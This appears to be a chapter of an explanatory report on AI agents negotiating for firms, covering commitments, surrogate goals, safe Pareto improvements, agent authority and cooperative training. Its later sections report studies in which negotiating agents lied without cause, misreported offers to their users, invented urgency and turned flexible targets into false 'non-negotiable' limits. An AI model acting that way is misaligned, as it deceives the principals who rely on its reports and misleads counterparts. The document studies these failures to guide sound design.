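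*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, was more ambitious, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from becoming a disaster.

### Committing to a principle before a number

Schelling observed that a convincing commitment usually rests on a principle. Few people would believe that a union would never move from a wage of $2.07½, but the union could commit to a cost-of-living increase that happened to produce that figure.

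Principles also reduce the risk of a clash, because two agents can commit to the same one. They cannot both get 60, but both can commit to the price in an industry index or to a mediator's proposal. Principles can conflict too, so the agents should choose the index or the mediator before either knows what figure it will produce. An agent committed to a principle can also change its number without breaking its word when the evidence changes.

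An agent should also avoid an ultimatum that leaves it no way to keep negotiating after the deadline. If it says "60 by Friday or the talks are over" and Friday passes without a deal, it must either go to arbitration or show that it was bluffing. It could be just as firm about its price while also saying what it will do next: "On the evidence we have, our price is 60. If we have not agreed by Friday, we will ask a mediator to propose a figure, and deliveries will continue in the meantime."

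### Noticing a deadlock

An agent may not detect that it is stuck. In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) had a team of AI agents try to get a sales meeting with a simulated executive. Fixed rules decided whether the executive agreed, and a language model only worded the replies. In one version of the task, agents whose first message failed never recovered. They politely reworded the same approach until a stopping rule ended the conversation at the fourth turn.

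In a harder version, the executive insisted that the agents follow a link to a confidentiality agreement, which their own instructions forbade. A fixed rule outside the agents detected this deadlock in all 15 runs. In five runs, the software then stopped, and the agents got no meeting. In another five, it erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a message the researchers had written in advance, and the agents got the meeting every time. In the last five, the software erased the record and a model wrote the recovery message. Every draft failed an automatic check of its wording, though a second model had approved four of them. The software sent the prewritten message instead, and the agents again got the meeting.

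The difference between none out of five and five out of five is less impressive than it sounds. The agents in the first group had no chance to recover, because the software stopped them as soon as it detected the deadlock. Nakatsu and Wang also wrote the successful message to satisfy acceptance rules they already knew, which no real negotiator could do. They never sent the message without erasing the record, so they can't show whether erasing it helped. The study does show that a simple outside rule can reliably detect a deadlock that its designers anticipated, and that a model's approval of its own message is a poor check.

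The supplier's software could count exchanges and have the agent stop making offers and ask for a mediator if neither side has changed its number or given a new reason in three exchanges. If the firm copies the erasure, it should keep a separate record of offers and promises, or its agent might break a promise it no longer remembers.

### Does an exit rob a commitment of its force?

If the manufacturer knows that the supplier's commitment will expire, it can wait. A 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, cited by Chlaß and Miettinen, supports this objection. People could choose how much it would cost them to back down from a demand, and their counterparts conceded more when backing down was prohibitively expensive.

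How much the commitment weakens depends on how much each side loses by waiting. Suppose a commitment to 60 expires on a fixed date, neither side can renew it, and the two then settle at 50. Each side loses *d* by waiting until that date.

If *d* is less than 10, a flexible counterpart waits and gets 50 − *d*, which is more than the 40 it would get by giving in. The agent that bound itself also gets 50 − *d*, when it could have had 50 without the commitment. Neither agent has a reason to bind itself, so both stay flexible and get 50.

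If *d* is between 10 and 15, the counterpart gives in at once, so the commitment still works. If both agents bind themselves, each gets 50 − *d*, which is still better than 35. But this milder clash makes binding more tempting. By the same calculation as before, when *d* is 12 each agent binds itself with probability 5/6 instead of 2/3. Each then expects only about 41.7, compared with 43.3 when commitments never expire. An expiry date should therefore be early enough that the counterpart loses little by waiting for it.

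The objection is right that an early expiry date removes the commitment's power to win 60. When both sides can bind themselves, they are better off without that power. But an agent whose counterpart cannot bind itself gets 50 when it could have had 60. Its principal may decide that the extra 10 is worth the risk of having misjudged the counterpart.

The date when commitments expire should also be certain and the same for both sides. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models negotiators whose commitments wear off at random and who can make new ones. The result is a war of attrition, which delays agreement.

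An agent needs firmer commitments to resist pressure, such as never raising its offer to end a stoppage. The exit from such a commitment should be one the counterpart cannot trigger by applying pressure. For example, the manufacturer's agent could commit to reviewing its offer of an even split only if the industry index moves by 5% or an independent expert finds an error in its figures. The supplier cannot cause either by holding back a shipment, so the commitment keeps most of its force, and the manufacturer can still revise its offer if the facts change.

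## Can a threat be made harmless even if it is carried out?

If the manufacturer's agent commits never to raise its offer to end a stoppage, and the supplier stops a shipment anyway, the manufacturer still loses 20. Clear signals and careful commitments make such stoppages less likely, but they will sometimes happen when the two sides misjudge each other. Another approach is to change what the supplier threatens to do, so that the manufacturer loses nothing even if the supplier carries out the threat.

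### A harmless target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that is worthless to its principal but that the agent cares about as much as the real one. In his example, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays, so she comes to care about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across as strongly as she does about staying alive. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and Alice is as likely to pay as before. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive. Nobody ordinarily makes such spheres, so the goal hardly affects the rest of her life.

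Developers may be able to change what an AI system cares about, which people can't easily do for themselves. The idea came from unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems.

Suppose the supplier's agent demands an extra 5 and threatens to withhold a shipment, which would cost the manufacturer 20 and the supplier 10. The manufacturer's agent pays 70% of the time. In the other 30%, it refuses and the supplier carries out the threat. Now suppose the manufacturer's agent responds the same way when the supplier instead threatens to burn 10 of its own money.

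| Average per threat | Supplier threatens to withhold | Supplier threatens to burn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from manufacturer to supplier | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Manufacturer's loss from executed threats | 6 | 0 |
| Supplier's loss from executed threats | 3 | 3 |

The manufacturer's total cost falls from 9.5 to 3.5, and the supplier still has a net gain of 0.5. The remaining 3.5 is the cost of being extorted, which a surrogate goal does not reduce.

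The supplier is indifferent between the two threats, so it might still choose to withhold the shipment. The manufacturer's agent could give it a reason to switch by treating the burning of 9 as equal to a withheld shipment. The supplier's average loss would then fall from 3 to 2.7, and both sides would be better off.

### Improvements that need no forecast

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call it safe if this holds however the negotiators would have bargained. Ordinary compromises aren't safe in this sense, because a supplier that is sure it will get 60 sees a guaranteed 50 as a loss, and the manufacturer may be equally sure of getting 60 itself.

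In the main example, Aliceland and another country both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert, backed by an army, or to refrain. The first number in each cell is Aliceland's result.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3 and −3 (war) | 2 and 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |

The two parliaments can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to send only the country's leader to make any demand. If both leaders turn up, no war follows and each country gets 1, but the parliaments instruct the commissions to treat that outcome as worth −3. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices, but whenever they would have gone to war, the two leaders meet in the desert instead.

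Oesterheld and Conitzer assume only that negotiators never choose an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Nobody has to estimate how likely war is. If the commissions played the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and the new instructions would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country without an army gets −5 if its neighbour sends troops.

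The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that two countries heading for war could instead hold a lottery for the disputed territory, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning the war.

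One version, called renegotiation, is for programs that can read each other's code. Each program bargains as it normally would. If the result is wasteful for both, the programs check whether they would accept the same improvement, and take it if so. In one example, two AI assistants each insist on their own principal's favourite meeting time, and the meeting never happens. With renegotiation, they agree on a third time, which is no better for either principal than accepting the other's favourite time, but better than not meeting.

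DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side prefers to be willing to renegotiate, and can secure at least the worst result it would get from any efficient deal. The most important assumption is that counterparts do not punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. The proof also requires programs that can read each other exactly, which is not possible with language models.

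Unlike the two countries, firms can easily pay each other. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players commit to destroying some of their gains, paying each other or trading with an outside party. In randomly generated games, these options, especially payments between players, produced larger and more frequent safe improvements than earlier methods.

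### Training models to treat burnt money as harm

A language model has no list of goals that a developer can add to. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could at least make models behave as though they had a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent business directory demands a fee from a restaurant owner. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about his restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. The model has to advise him whether to pay.

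The researchers compared four methods:

| Method | How it works | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Instructions explain the surrogate goal | Poor | Often large |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on example answers | Best | Mixed |
| Three steps | The model detects a burning threat, translates it into an ordinary one and responds to the translation | Close second | Smallest |
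| Three steps with a trained translator | The same, with fine-tuning for the translation | Good | Small |

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the burning threat with how often the unmodified model had given in to the ordinary one. For fine-tuning, they used GPT-3.5's own answers to ordinary threats as the correct answers to burning threats, which worked better than using answers from the stronger GPT-4. They trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32.

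The three-step method runs each step in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision is given only an ordinary threat. In a single conversation, the model might refuse the demand because burning money would not hurt its user. Refusing would be sensible in that one case, but it would give the threatener a reason to go back to threatening real harm.

The researchers also checked whether the models had become averse to burning money in general. Such an agent could waste its principal's resources, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. In 1,216 scenarios without a coercive threat, the three-step method shifted the models' choices by roughly 1–5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The single prompt shifted them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 when they did not. The prompt also made Claude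 3 Opus much worse at some standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions. The three-step method did well partly because it leaves a question unchanged when the model detects no burning threat.

One preliminary result is worrying for anyone who deploys a negotiating agent. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Other models never gave in. Oesterheld and colleagues had to add long instructions about when to yield before they could test surrogate goals, so the behaviour they matched came partly from those instructions.

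The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning dates from April 2024. Current models would probably follow the single prompt more accurately, but they might also be quicker to see that a threat to burn money is harmless. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk still finds current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background material. The experiments also tested only the target of the threat, with no model or person playing the threatener, so they can't show whether a supplier would switch to burning money.

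### Would the supplier switch?

The supplier will threaten to burn money only if it believes that the manufacturer's agent will respond as it would to a withheld shipment. Baumann points out that if the supplier doesn't believe this, no extra harm is done. The supplier threatens to withhold the shipment, as it would have done anyway, and the agent responds as it always did.

However, an agent with a good surrogate goal will struggle to convince others that it has one. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers infer what an agent values from what it does, and an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal does nothing to pursue it until someone makes a threat. He hopes that developers can make the goals of advanced AI systems visible to everyone. The three-step method might help sooner, because a firm could let an auditor inspect the software that translates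 burning threats and confirm that the model making the decision receives only the translation.

The two threats must also cost the supplier the same amount to carry out. Suppose withholding a shipment exposes the supplier to an average contract penalty of 4 on top of the 10. A threat to withhold would then be worth 3.5 − 0.3 × 14 = −0.7 to the supplier, so it would not make one. But a threat to burn 10 would still be worth 0.5, so the surrogate goal would create a threat that did not exist before. The manufacturer's agent should therefore treat only a burn of about 14 as equal to a withheld shipment. Baumann calls such a goal threatener-neutral, because it makes threats neither more nor less attractive.

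The manufacturer may not know the supplier's true costs. If the supplier could resell the withheld goods and lose only 7, it would rather withhold them than burn 9. The agent could accept a burn of 6 instead, but then every supplier whose true cost is 10 could carry out its threat and lose only 6. Baumann sees a trade-off between deflecting more threats and keeping a strong bargaining position.

A supplier might also threaten to do both, to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests an open-ended surrogate goal, so that the supplier can raise them by threatening to burn more money instead. The agent must also check that whoever threatens to burn money could have done the harm it stands for. Otherwise, anyone with 10 to burn could demand 5 from the manufacturer.

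Burning money is wasteful, and Baumann considers a version in which carrying out the threat does some good. For example, the manufacturer's agent could treat a donation of 10 to a hospital as equal to a withheld shipment. He thinks this version is especially fragile. A donation may also bring the supplier good publicity, so it would lose less by threatening.

### The temptation to refuse

Once every supplier threatens only to burn money, the manufacturer can save 3.5 per threat by never giving in. If its agent gives in to burning threats only half the time, such a threat is worth 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 to the supplier, while a threat to withhold shipments is still worth 0.5. The supplier can foresee this and will go back to threatening to withhold shipments, so the manufacturer will lose the benefit of its surrogate goal.

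Renegotiation has a similar weakness. Two agents might arrange to use a cheaper arbitrator when both have bound themselves to demand 60. Because a clash would then be less costly, they would be tempted to bind themselves more often, as they were with a late expiry date, and both can end up worse off. The arrangement is safe only if the agents bargain as they would have without it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as a central problem. One condition it proposes is that an agent make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the arrangement. A stricter condition is that the agent make the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. The Center has not settled whether this stricter condition is necessary.

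It may also help to adopt the surrogate goal before deciding how to bargain. An agent that already cares about burnt money has a reason not to provoke threats to burn it, whereas a manager who sets the bargaining policy first and adds the surrogate goal later has no such reason. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying human representatives according to the altered values, and a firm could similarly score its AI agent as having lost 20 whenever a supplier burns money. But the firm itself loses nothing, and it can still replace the agent with a tougher one.

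### When there is nothing harmless to threaten

A surrogate goal can deflect harm only if the supplier inflicts it to pressure the manufacturer. If the supplier withholds goods because another customer will pay more, it wants the sale to that customer, and burning money would not replace that sale.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were simple in other ways. Each ordinary threat had an obvious equivalent that involved burning money, and the target could only give in or refuse. A real manufacturer could respond to a withheld shipment by buying parts elsewhere, but it is unclear which response to burnt money would match that. A stopped shipment might also draw in the manufacturer's own customers, who would not notice a supplier burning money. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, instead of comparing answers one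 by one.

### Why not simply never give in?

An agent firmly committed never to pay can do better than one with a surrogate goal. If the supplier believes the commitment, it makes no threats and the manufacturer loses nothing. If the supplier goes ahead anyway with probability *s*, the manufacturer loses 20*s* on average, which is less than the 3.5 it loses with a surrogate goal as long as *s* is below 17.5%.

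Baumann objects that refusing to pay takes something away from the threatener, who may punish the refusal to discourage others from adopting the same policy. That punishment would fall on something the principal cares about. He admits this objection is not decisive, and suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and a tougher policy afterwards, so that any punishment also falls on the harmless target. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a surrogate goal leaves the other side no worse off and doesn't require anyone to judge how strong each side's bargaining position is.

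Refusing to pay is probably the better policy for an ordinary supply contract, because a court can make the supplier compensate the manufacturer for a withheld shipment. A board would also find it hard to explain why its agent paid 5 to stop a supplier from burning its own money. Surrogate goals make more sense where one executed threat could do damage that no court can repair. Baumann was originally concerned with threats by powerful AI systems to kill people.

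## What may the agent decide without asking the people it represents?

A board that learns its agent paid 5 to stop a supplier from burning money will want to know who approved the payment. Restraint raises the same question because it can also lose the principal money. If the supplier's agent accepts 40 to keep the talks friendly when it could have had 50, it gives up 10 of the supplier's money. If it withholds a shipment, the supplier loses 10 at once and may face retaliation. The agent may make either move only if the supplier has authorised it.

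The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what its principal, the party it represents, has told it to do. It has apparent authority when the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to think the agent may act for it, and the principal can then be bound by what the agent agrees to. If a supplier's agent has closed a hundred contracts unaided, the supplier may find it hard to get out of the next one, even if the price is below a minimum of 45 that it had privately given the agent. Lawyers still disagree about how well these rules fit software, so a firm is safer if it tells counterparts at the start what its agent may agree to.

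### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its models. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. Claude may keep its opinions to itself, but it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", including the manufacturer's agent. This passage appears in the forum post *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*.

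Anthropic's chapter *Avoiding harm* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. It generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what someone asked it to do. An agent that decides by itself to stop a shipment therefore has more to justify than one whose principal told it to.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. An agent told to "get this settled" will often face such situations. An earlier version, *Model Spec* (2025), gave the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a desktop and loses every file. A negotiating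 agent could likewise take an instruction to settle too literally and concede everything.

Three of the new rules in OpenAI's Model Spec concern what an agent may decide on its own. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret, but must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made". So an agent that thinks its principal would probably take 45 still has to ask. Another rule stops a model from getting around a restriction by delegating. A supplier's agent that may not withhold goods, for example, cannot ask the warehouse's agent to delay them by losing the paperwork. OpenAI also made the control of side effects a rule that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little difference in practice.

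Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts more weight on control. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide models from 2027. Under that kind of control, a negotiating agent would have to let its principal stop it or change its limits during talks.

None of these rules settles when an agent may threaten a counterpart on its user's behalf. The contractor comparison rules out some threats, such as stopping a hospital's supplies to win a better price from its distributor. But delaying a shipment of car parts is lawful pressure under some contracts and a breach of others, and it harms a counterpart that may be using the same tactic. The principal therefore has to tell the agent when it may make such threats.

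### Warnings and threats

A speaker gives a warning by telling the counterpart about something that will happen anyway, and makes a threat by announcing harm they would do only to win. "Our factory closes for maintenance on Friday, so later orders will ship two weeks late" is a warning, because the factory will close anyway. "Accept 60 or we will hold your order for two weeks" is a threat, even though the delay is the same.

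The same statement can be a warning or a threat, depending on how the offer compares with the alternative. Suppose the supplier's agent says it will go to arbitration, which is worth 35 to the supplier. If the manufacturer's final offer is 30, the agent is giving a warning, since the supplier would do better in arbitration. If the final offer is 40, arbitration would leave the supplier 5 worse off, so the agent is either threatening to hurt both sides or bluffing.

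An agent may give true warnings without approval, as long as they reveal nothing confidential. It shouldn't make threats without approval, partly because it can't make them honestly. For example, only a supplier can decide whether to stop a shipment. If its agent says "we will stop it" before the supplier has decided, the agent is either misstating what will happen or committing the supplier to a harmful act that nobody chose.

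A firm could make a threat look like a warning by automating it. If a supplier programs its warehouse to hold goods whenever a customer refuses a price rise, its agent can truthfully say that the system will hold them. This is still a threat, because the supplier wrote the rule to make customers accept the price rise.

### Can an honest agent bargain well?

An agent can be honest without revealing its limit. Suppose the supplier will take anything above 40, and the manufacturer's agent asks the supplier's agent for its lowest price. The supplier's agent can reply "I won't discuss our limits," but "We cannot go below 50" would be a lie. It can also make a high opening offer without lying. "Our offer is 55" is true even though the supplier would accept less, because it states only what the supplier is proposing.

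OpenAI's new Model Spec includes an everyday case of the same distinction, described in Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026). A user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy. Inventing an allergy to explain the change would be a different matter.

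However, refusing to answer can reveal a secret. If the agent says "we have another buyer" whenever that is true and declines to answer otherwise, the manufacturer will soon learn that a refusal means there is no other buyer. An agent that wants to keep such facts private has to decline every time, even when the answer would help.

Bluffing is tempting because a successful lie can be worth a lot. Suppose the supplier's agent truthfully says that another buyer would pay 60. Only prices between 60 and 65 then suit both sides, and the agents would normally settle halfway, at 62.5. If the manufacturer doesn't believe the claim, it offers 50, the supplier sells elsewhere for 60, and the manufacturer gets 35 from its own alternative. If the manufacturer believes it, the supplier gets 62.5 and the manufacturer 37.5, so each is 2.5 better off. But a supplier with no other buyer would gain 12.5 by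 lying successfully, since it would get 62.5 instead of 50.

One undetected lie is therefore worth as much as five honest claims, so an honest agent is at a disadvantage in a single negotiation where nobody can check. Lying becomes less useful when counterparts compare notes or keep transcripts, because they stop believing even the true claims of a supplier they have caught lying. A lying agent also has to decide which lies to tell, and one that invents buyers to help its principal may also invent facts when it reports back.

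### Agents that never asked

In Project Deal, the staff market described earlier, Anthropic had Claude interview each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style. Each participant had a budget of $100. The company then ran four versions of the market at once, one of which was real. Agents could not go back to the people they represented with questions in any version.

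Most people were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, a mistake it could have avoided by asking him. Another, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had been busy "moving into my new place", though no one had asked it to lie and it gained nothing by lying. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a human talking to people online.

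More worryingly, some people were represented poorly and didn't notice. In two versions of the market, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A principal who is happy with an agent's deals may not know what a better agent would have got.

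### Agents that reported to someone

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests how bringing the principal into a negotiation affects the agent. Eight models played seven bargaining games, including the sale of a bicycle, the division of camping supplies and a contract for an engineer. In one condition, both agents received only written descriptions of what their users wanted. In the other, one agent could privately consult a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who had to consent to the final deal. There were 11,200 runs across the two conditions.

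The researchers also tried a user who gave guidance only at the start, and a passive one who answered everything with lines like "I'll leave it to you". Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the transcripts for misconduct. Misconduct toward users meant misreporting an offer, claiming actions the agent had not taken, or inventing urgency. Misconduct toward counterparts meant misstating the negotiation so far, inventing urgency, or offering terms outside the game.

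| Condition | Change in payout | Runs with misconduct toward the user | Runs with misconduct toward the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | – | Impossible | 2.6% |
| Passive user | No clear change | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Guidance at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Fully involved user | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Users who took part got better deals, mainly in games about a single price. Their agents conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. But much of the misconduct occurred even with a passive user. In one run, an agent told its passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead and then blamed "the system". Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in 50% of runs, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

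Agents with users also became more rigid, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, up from 2.9%. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the counterpart it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues count this separately from misconduct because it can be a legitimate tactic. By Anthropic's standard it is a lie, and it can also put the principal in a commitment trap they had tried to avoid.

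The misconduct and the false limits were each at most weakly linked to payouts. That is mildly encouraging for honest agents, but it doesn't prove that bluffing fails, because many of these false statements look like errors rather than calculated bluffs. The judge was also imperfect, and the researchers checked it against one author's labels for only 20 transcripts.

When Pan and colleagues no longer required the user's final consent in a follow-up with four of the models, misconduct toward users fell from 13.4% to 4.3% of runs, while the gain in payout hardly changed. Part of that drop occurred because an agent that doesn't have to report a deal has fewer chances to misreport it. Letting users read the agents' conversation did not reduce misconduct (13.9%), but the researchers did not measure how often those users were fooled.

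A firm should keep the approval step but stop relying on the agent's summary. When the supplier's agent asks a manager to approve 48, the software can copy the manufacturer's latest offer, its deadline and any rejected alternatives straight from the log. The manager can then see whether "final offer" was the manufacturer's phrase or the agent's.

### Who decides what

The supplier could divide authority as follows, with the limits set before talks begin.

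| Move | Who decides | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, checking evidence, giving true warnings, offering any price from 50 up | The agent | Does not arise |
| Protective steps agreed in advance, such as pausing new credit to a customer that has stopped paying | The agent, up to a fixed amount, with an immediate report | The step stays in place and does not grow |
| A price below 50, a longer contract or any new term | A manager | The last authorised offer stands |
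| A threat, a withheld shipment or a public accusation | A named senior person | The agent does not do it, and deliveries continue |
| A commitment the agent cannot later revise | A named senior person | The agent stays flexible |

The default matters because counterparts will learn it. If the agent accepted the current offer whenever its manager failed to answer, the manufacturer would send its ultimatums at midnight. If the agent retaliated by default, a truck that broke down on Saturday could lead to a stoppage before anyone came to work on Monday. If the agent keeps the last authorised offer open and causes no new harm, the counterpart has little to gain from acting when the manager is unavailable.

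Under this default, the supplier loses 5 if the manufacturer demands an answer to its offer of 40 tonight, while the supplier's manager is asleep, and then files for arbitration tomorrow. The agent can reduce the risk by asking for more time and explaining why: "I am not authorised to accept 40. A manager can answer by ten tomorrow, and our offer of 50 stands until then." It must say this only when it is true, since inventing a manager would be another bluff. If one missed deadline could cost far more than 5, the firm needs someone on call, especially as deadlines made several models more aggressive in simulated crises.

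The agent should ask first when acting alone risks a larger average loss than waiting would cause. Suppose a day's delay loses the principal 1 unit of value, and there is a 20% chance that the principal would object to a further concession. If the concession is worth 10 units, acting alone risks an average loss of 2, so the agent should ask. If it is worth 2 units, the average loss is 0.4, so the agent should go ahead. This assumes that the person the agent asks catches every mistake. If that person catches only half of them, asking about the larger concession prevents an average loss of 1, which only offsets the loss from the delay.

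Managers are more likely to approve offers without reading them if the agent asks for approval too often. A firm with 1,000 negotiations that required approval for five offers in each, at three minutes per offer, would need 250 hours of managers' time. If it required approval only when a negotiation went beyond the agent's limits, and 40 did, managers could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in ten hours.

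Sometimes the principal is the one who wants to escalate. A sales director furious about an unpaid invoice might tell the agent to stop every delivery that night. The agent should point out what this would cost and suggest a narrower step, much as OpenAI's model may question an angry email. If the director still wants to go ahead, and the order is lawful, within the director's authority and won't seriously harm outsiders, the director decides. The agent has no authority to secretly let the deliveries continue, even for the sake of restraint.

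## How can restraint be trained without training submission?

Rules about authority limit what an agent may do, but they don't teach it to bargain well within those limits. Developers usually teach such skills through reinforcement learning, letting a model try many actions and adjusting it toward those that earn more reward. They have to decide what to reward, and both obvious choices cause problems.

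In an earlier example, threatening to withhold a shipment gained the supplier 0.5 on average and cost the manufacturer 9.5. If a developer rewards the supplier's agent for the supplier's own result, the agent would learn to make that threat. If the developer instead rewards the two sides' combined result, the agent would learn to give in. It would receive 100 for any settlement of the dispute over 100, even if it accepted 40 or 10 for the supplier, but only 70 if its refusal led to arbitration.

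### Greed from ordinary training

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested both rewards in ten-round, two-player games. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before and the moves labelled A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise it.

In another game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players see all the values. Each player requests a quantity of each item. If the requests total more than the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests.

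The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information, since each player has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The players divide ten coins, each worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both request coins at the same time. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it.

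If both players always request all ten coins, they get five each, which are worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 per round. If they tell the truth and leave every coin to the player with the winning hand, each averages 50.

When Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent for its own score, models from several developers learned to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models at first scored better than constant defection would, but they lost that advantage as training continued. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still requested all the coins.

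Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as fixed, ignoring that that player also learns from the agent's requests. An agent gets more coins in a round by requesting more, whatever the other player requests, so training pushes it to request more. Once both players request everything, neither gains by being the only one to ask for less.

Rewarding the sum of both scores solved this problem but left agents open to exploitation. Agents with this reward earned 49.9 with each other, almost the maximum. They earned only 17.5 against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. An agent that gave up the coins on losing hands but requested all ten on winning hands would have averaged 25. These agents earned less, so they probably asked for too little even when the coins were worth more to them.

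### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced for small neural networks. The method changes how much credit an agent gets for each move.

A move's advantage is how much better than usual the game went for a player from that move onward. To estimate it, the researchers run several games from the same starting conditions. They add up what the player earned from that round on, counting later rounds slightly less, and subtract the average from the other games. If the agent's own advantage in round *t* is *A*<sub>t</sub> and its counterpart's is *B*<sub>t</sub>, the agent's move gets this credit:

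credit<sub>t</sub> = *A*<sub>t</sub> + *βγ* × *B*<sub>t</sub> × (*γA*<sub>t−1</sub> + *γ*²*A*<sub>t−2</sub> + *γ*³*A*<sub>t−3</sub> + …)

Training then changes the model's parameters, *θ*, in proportion to the sum over all rounds of

credit<sub>t</sub> × ∇<sub>θ</sub> log *π*<sub>θ</sub>(move<sub>t</sub>)

Here *π*<sub>θ</sub>(move<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the move it made, and ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. Positive credit therefore makes the move more likely in future, and negative credit makes it less likely.

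The first term, *A*<sub>t</sub>, is the agent's own success, and it is the only term ordinary training uses. The sum in brackets is the agent's recent record, positive if the game has been going well for the agent and negative if it has been going badly. The discount *γ*, set at 0.9 or 0.96, makes older rounds count less. *B*<sub>t</sub> is positive if the round went well for the counterpart. The strength *β*, set between 0.5 and 2, determines how much the added term counts. If *β* were zero, the method would be ordinary training.

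The formula multiplies the agent's record by the counterpart's advantage, so the agent gets extra credit for helping its counterpart when that record is good and for hurting its counterpart when the record is bad. Suppose *β* is 1, *γ* is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. Sharing gives the agent an advantage of −1 and its counterpart +1, and grabbing reverses these values.

| Agent's advantage in the earlier round | Credit for sharing | Credit for grabbing |
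|---|---|---|
| +2 | −1 + 1.62 = 0.62 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| −2 | −1 − 1.62 = −2.62 | 1 + 1.62 = 2.62 |

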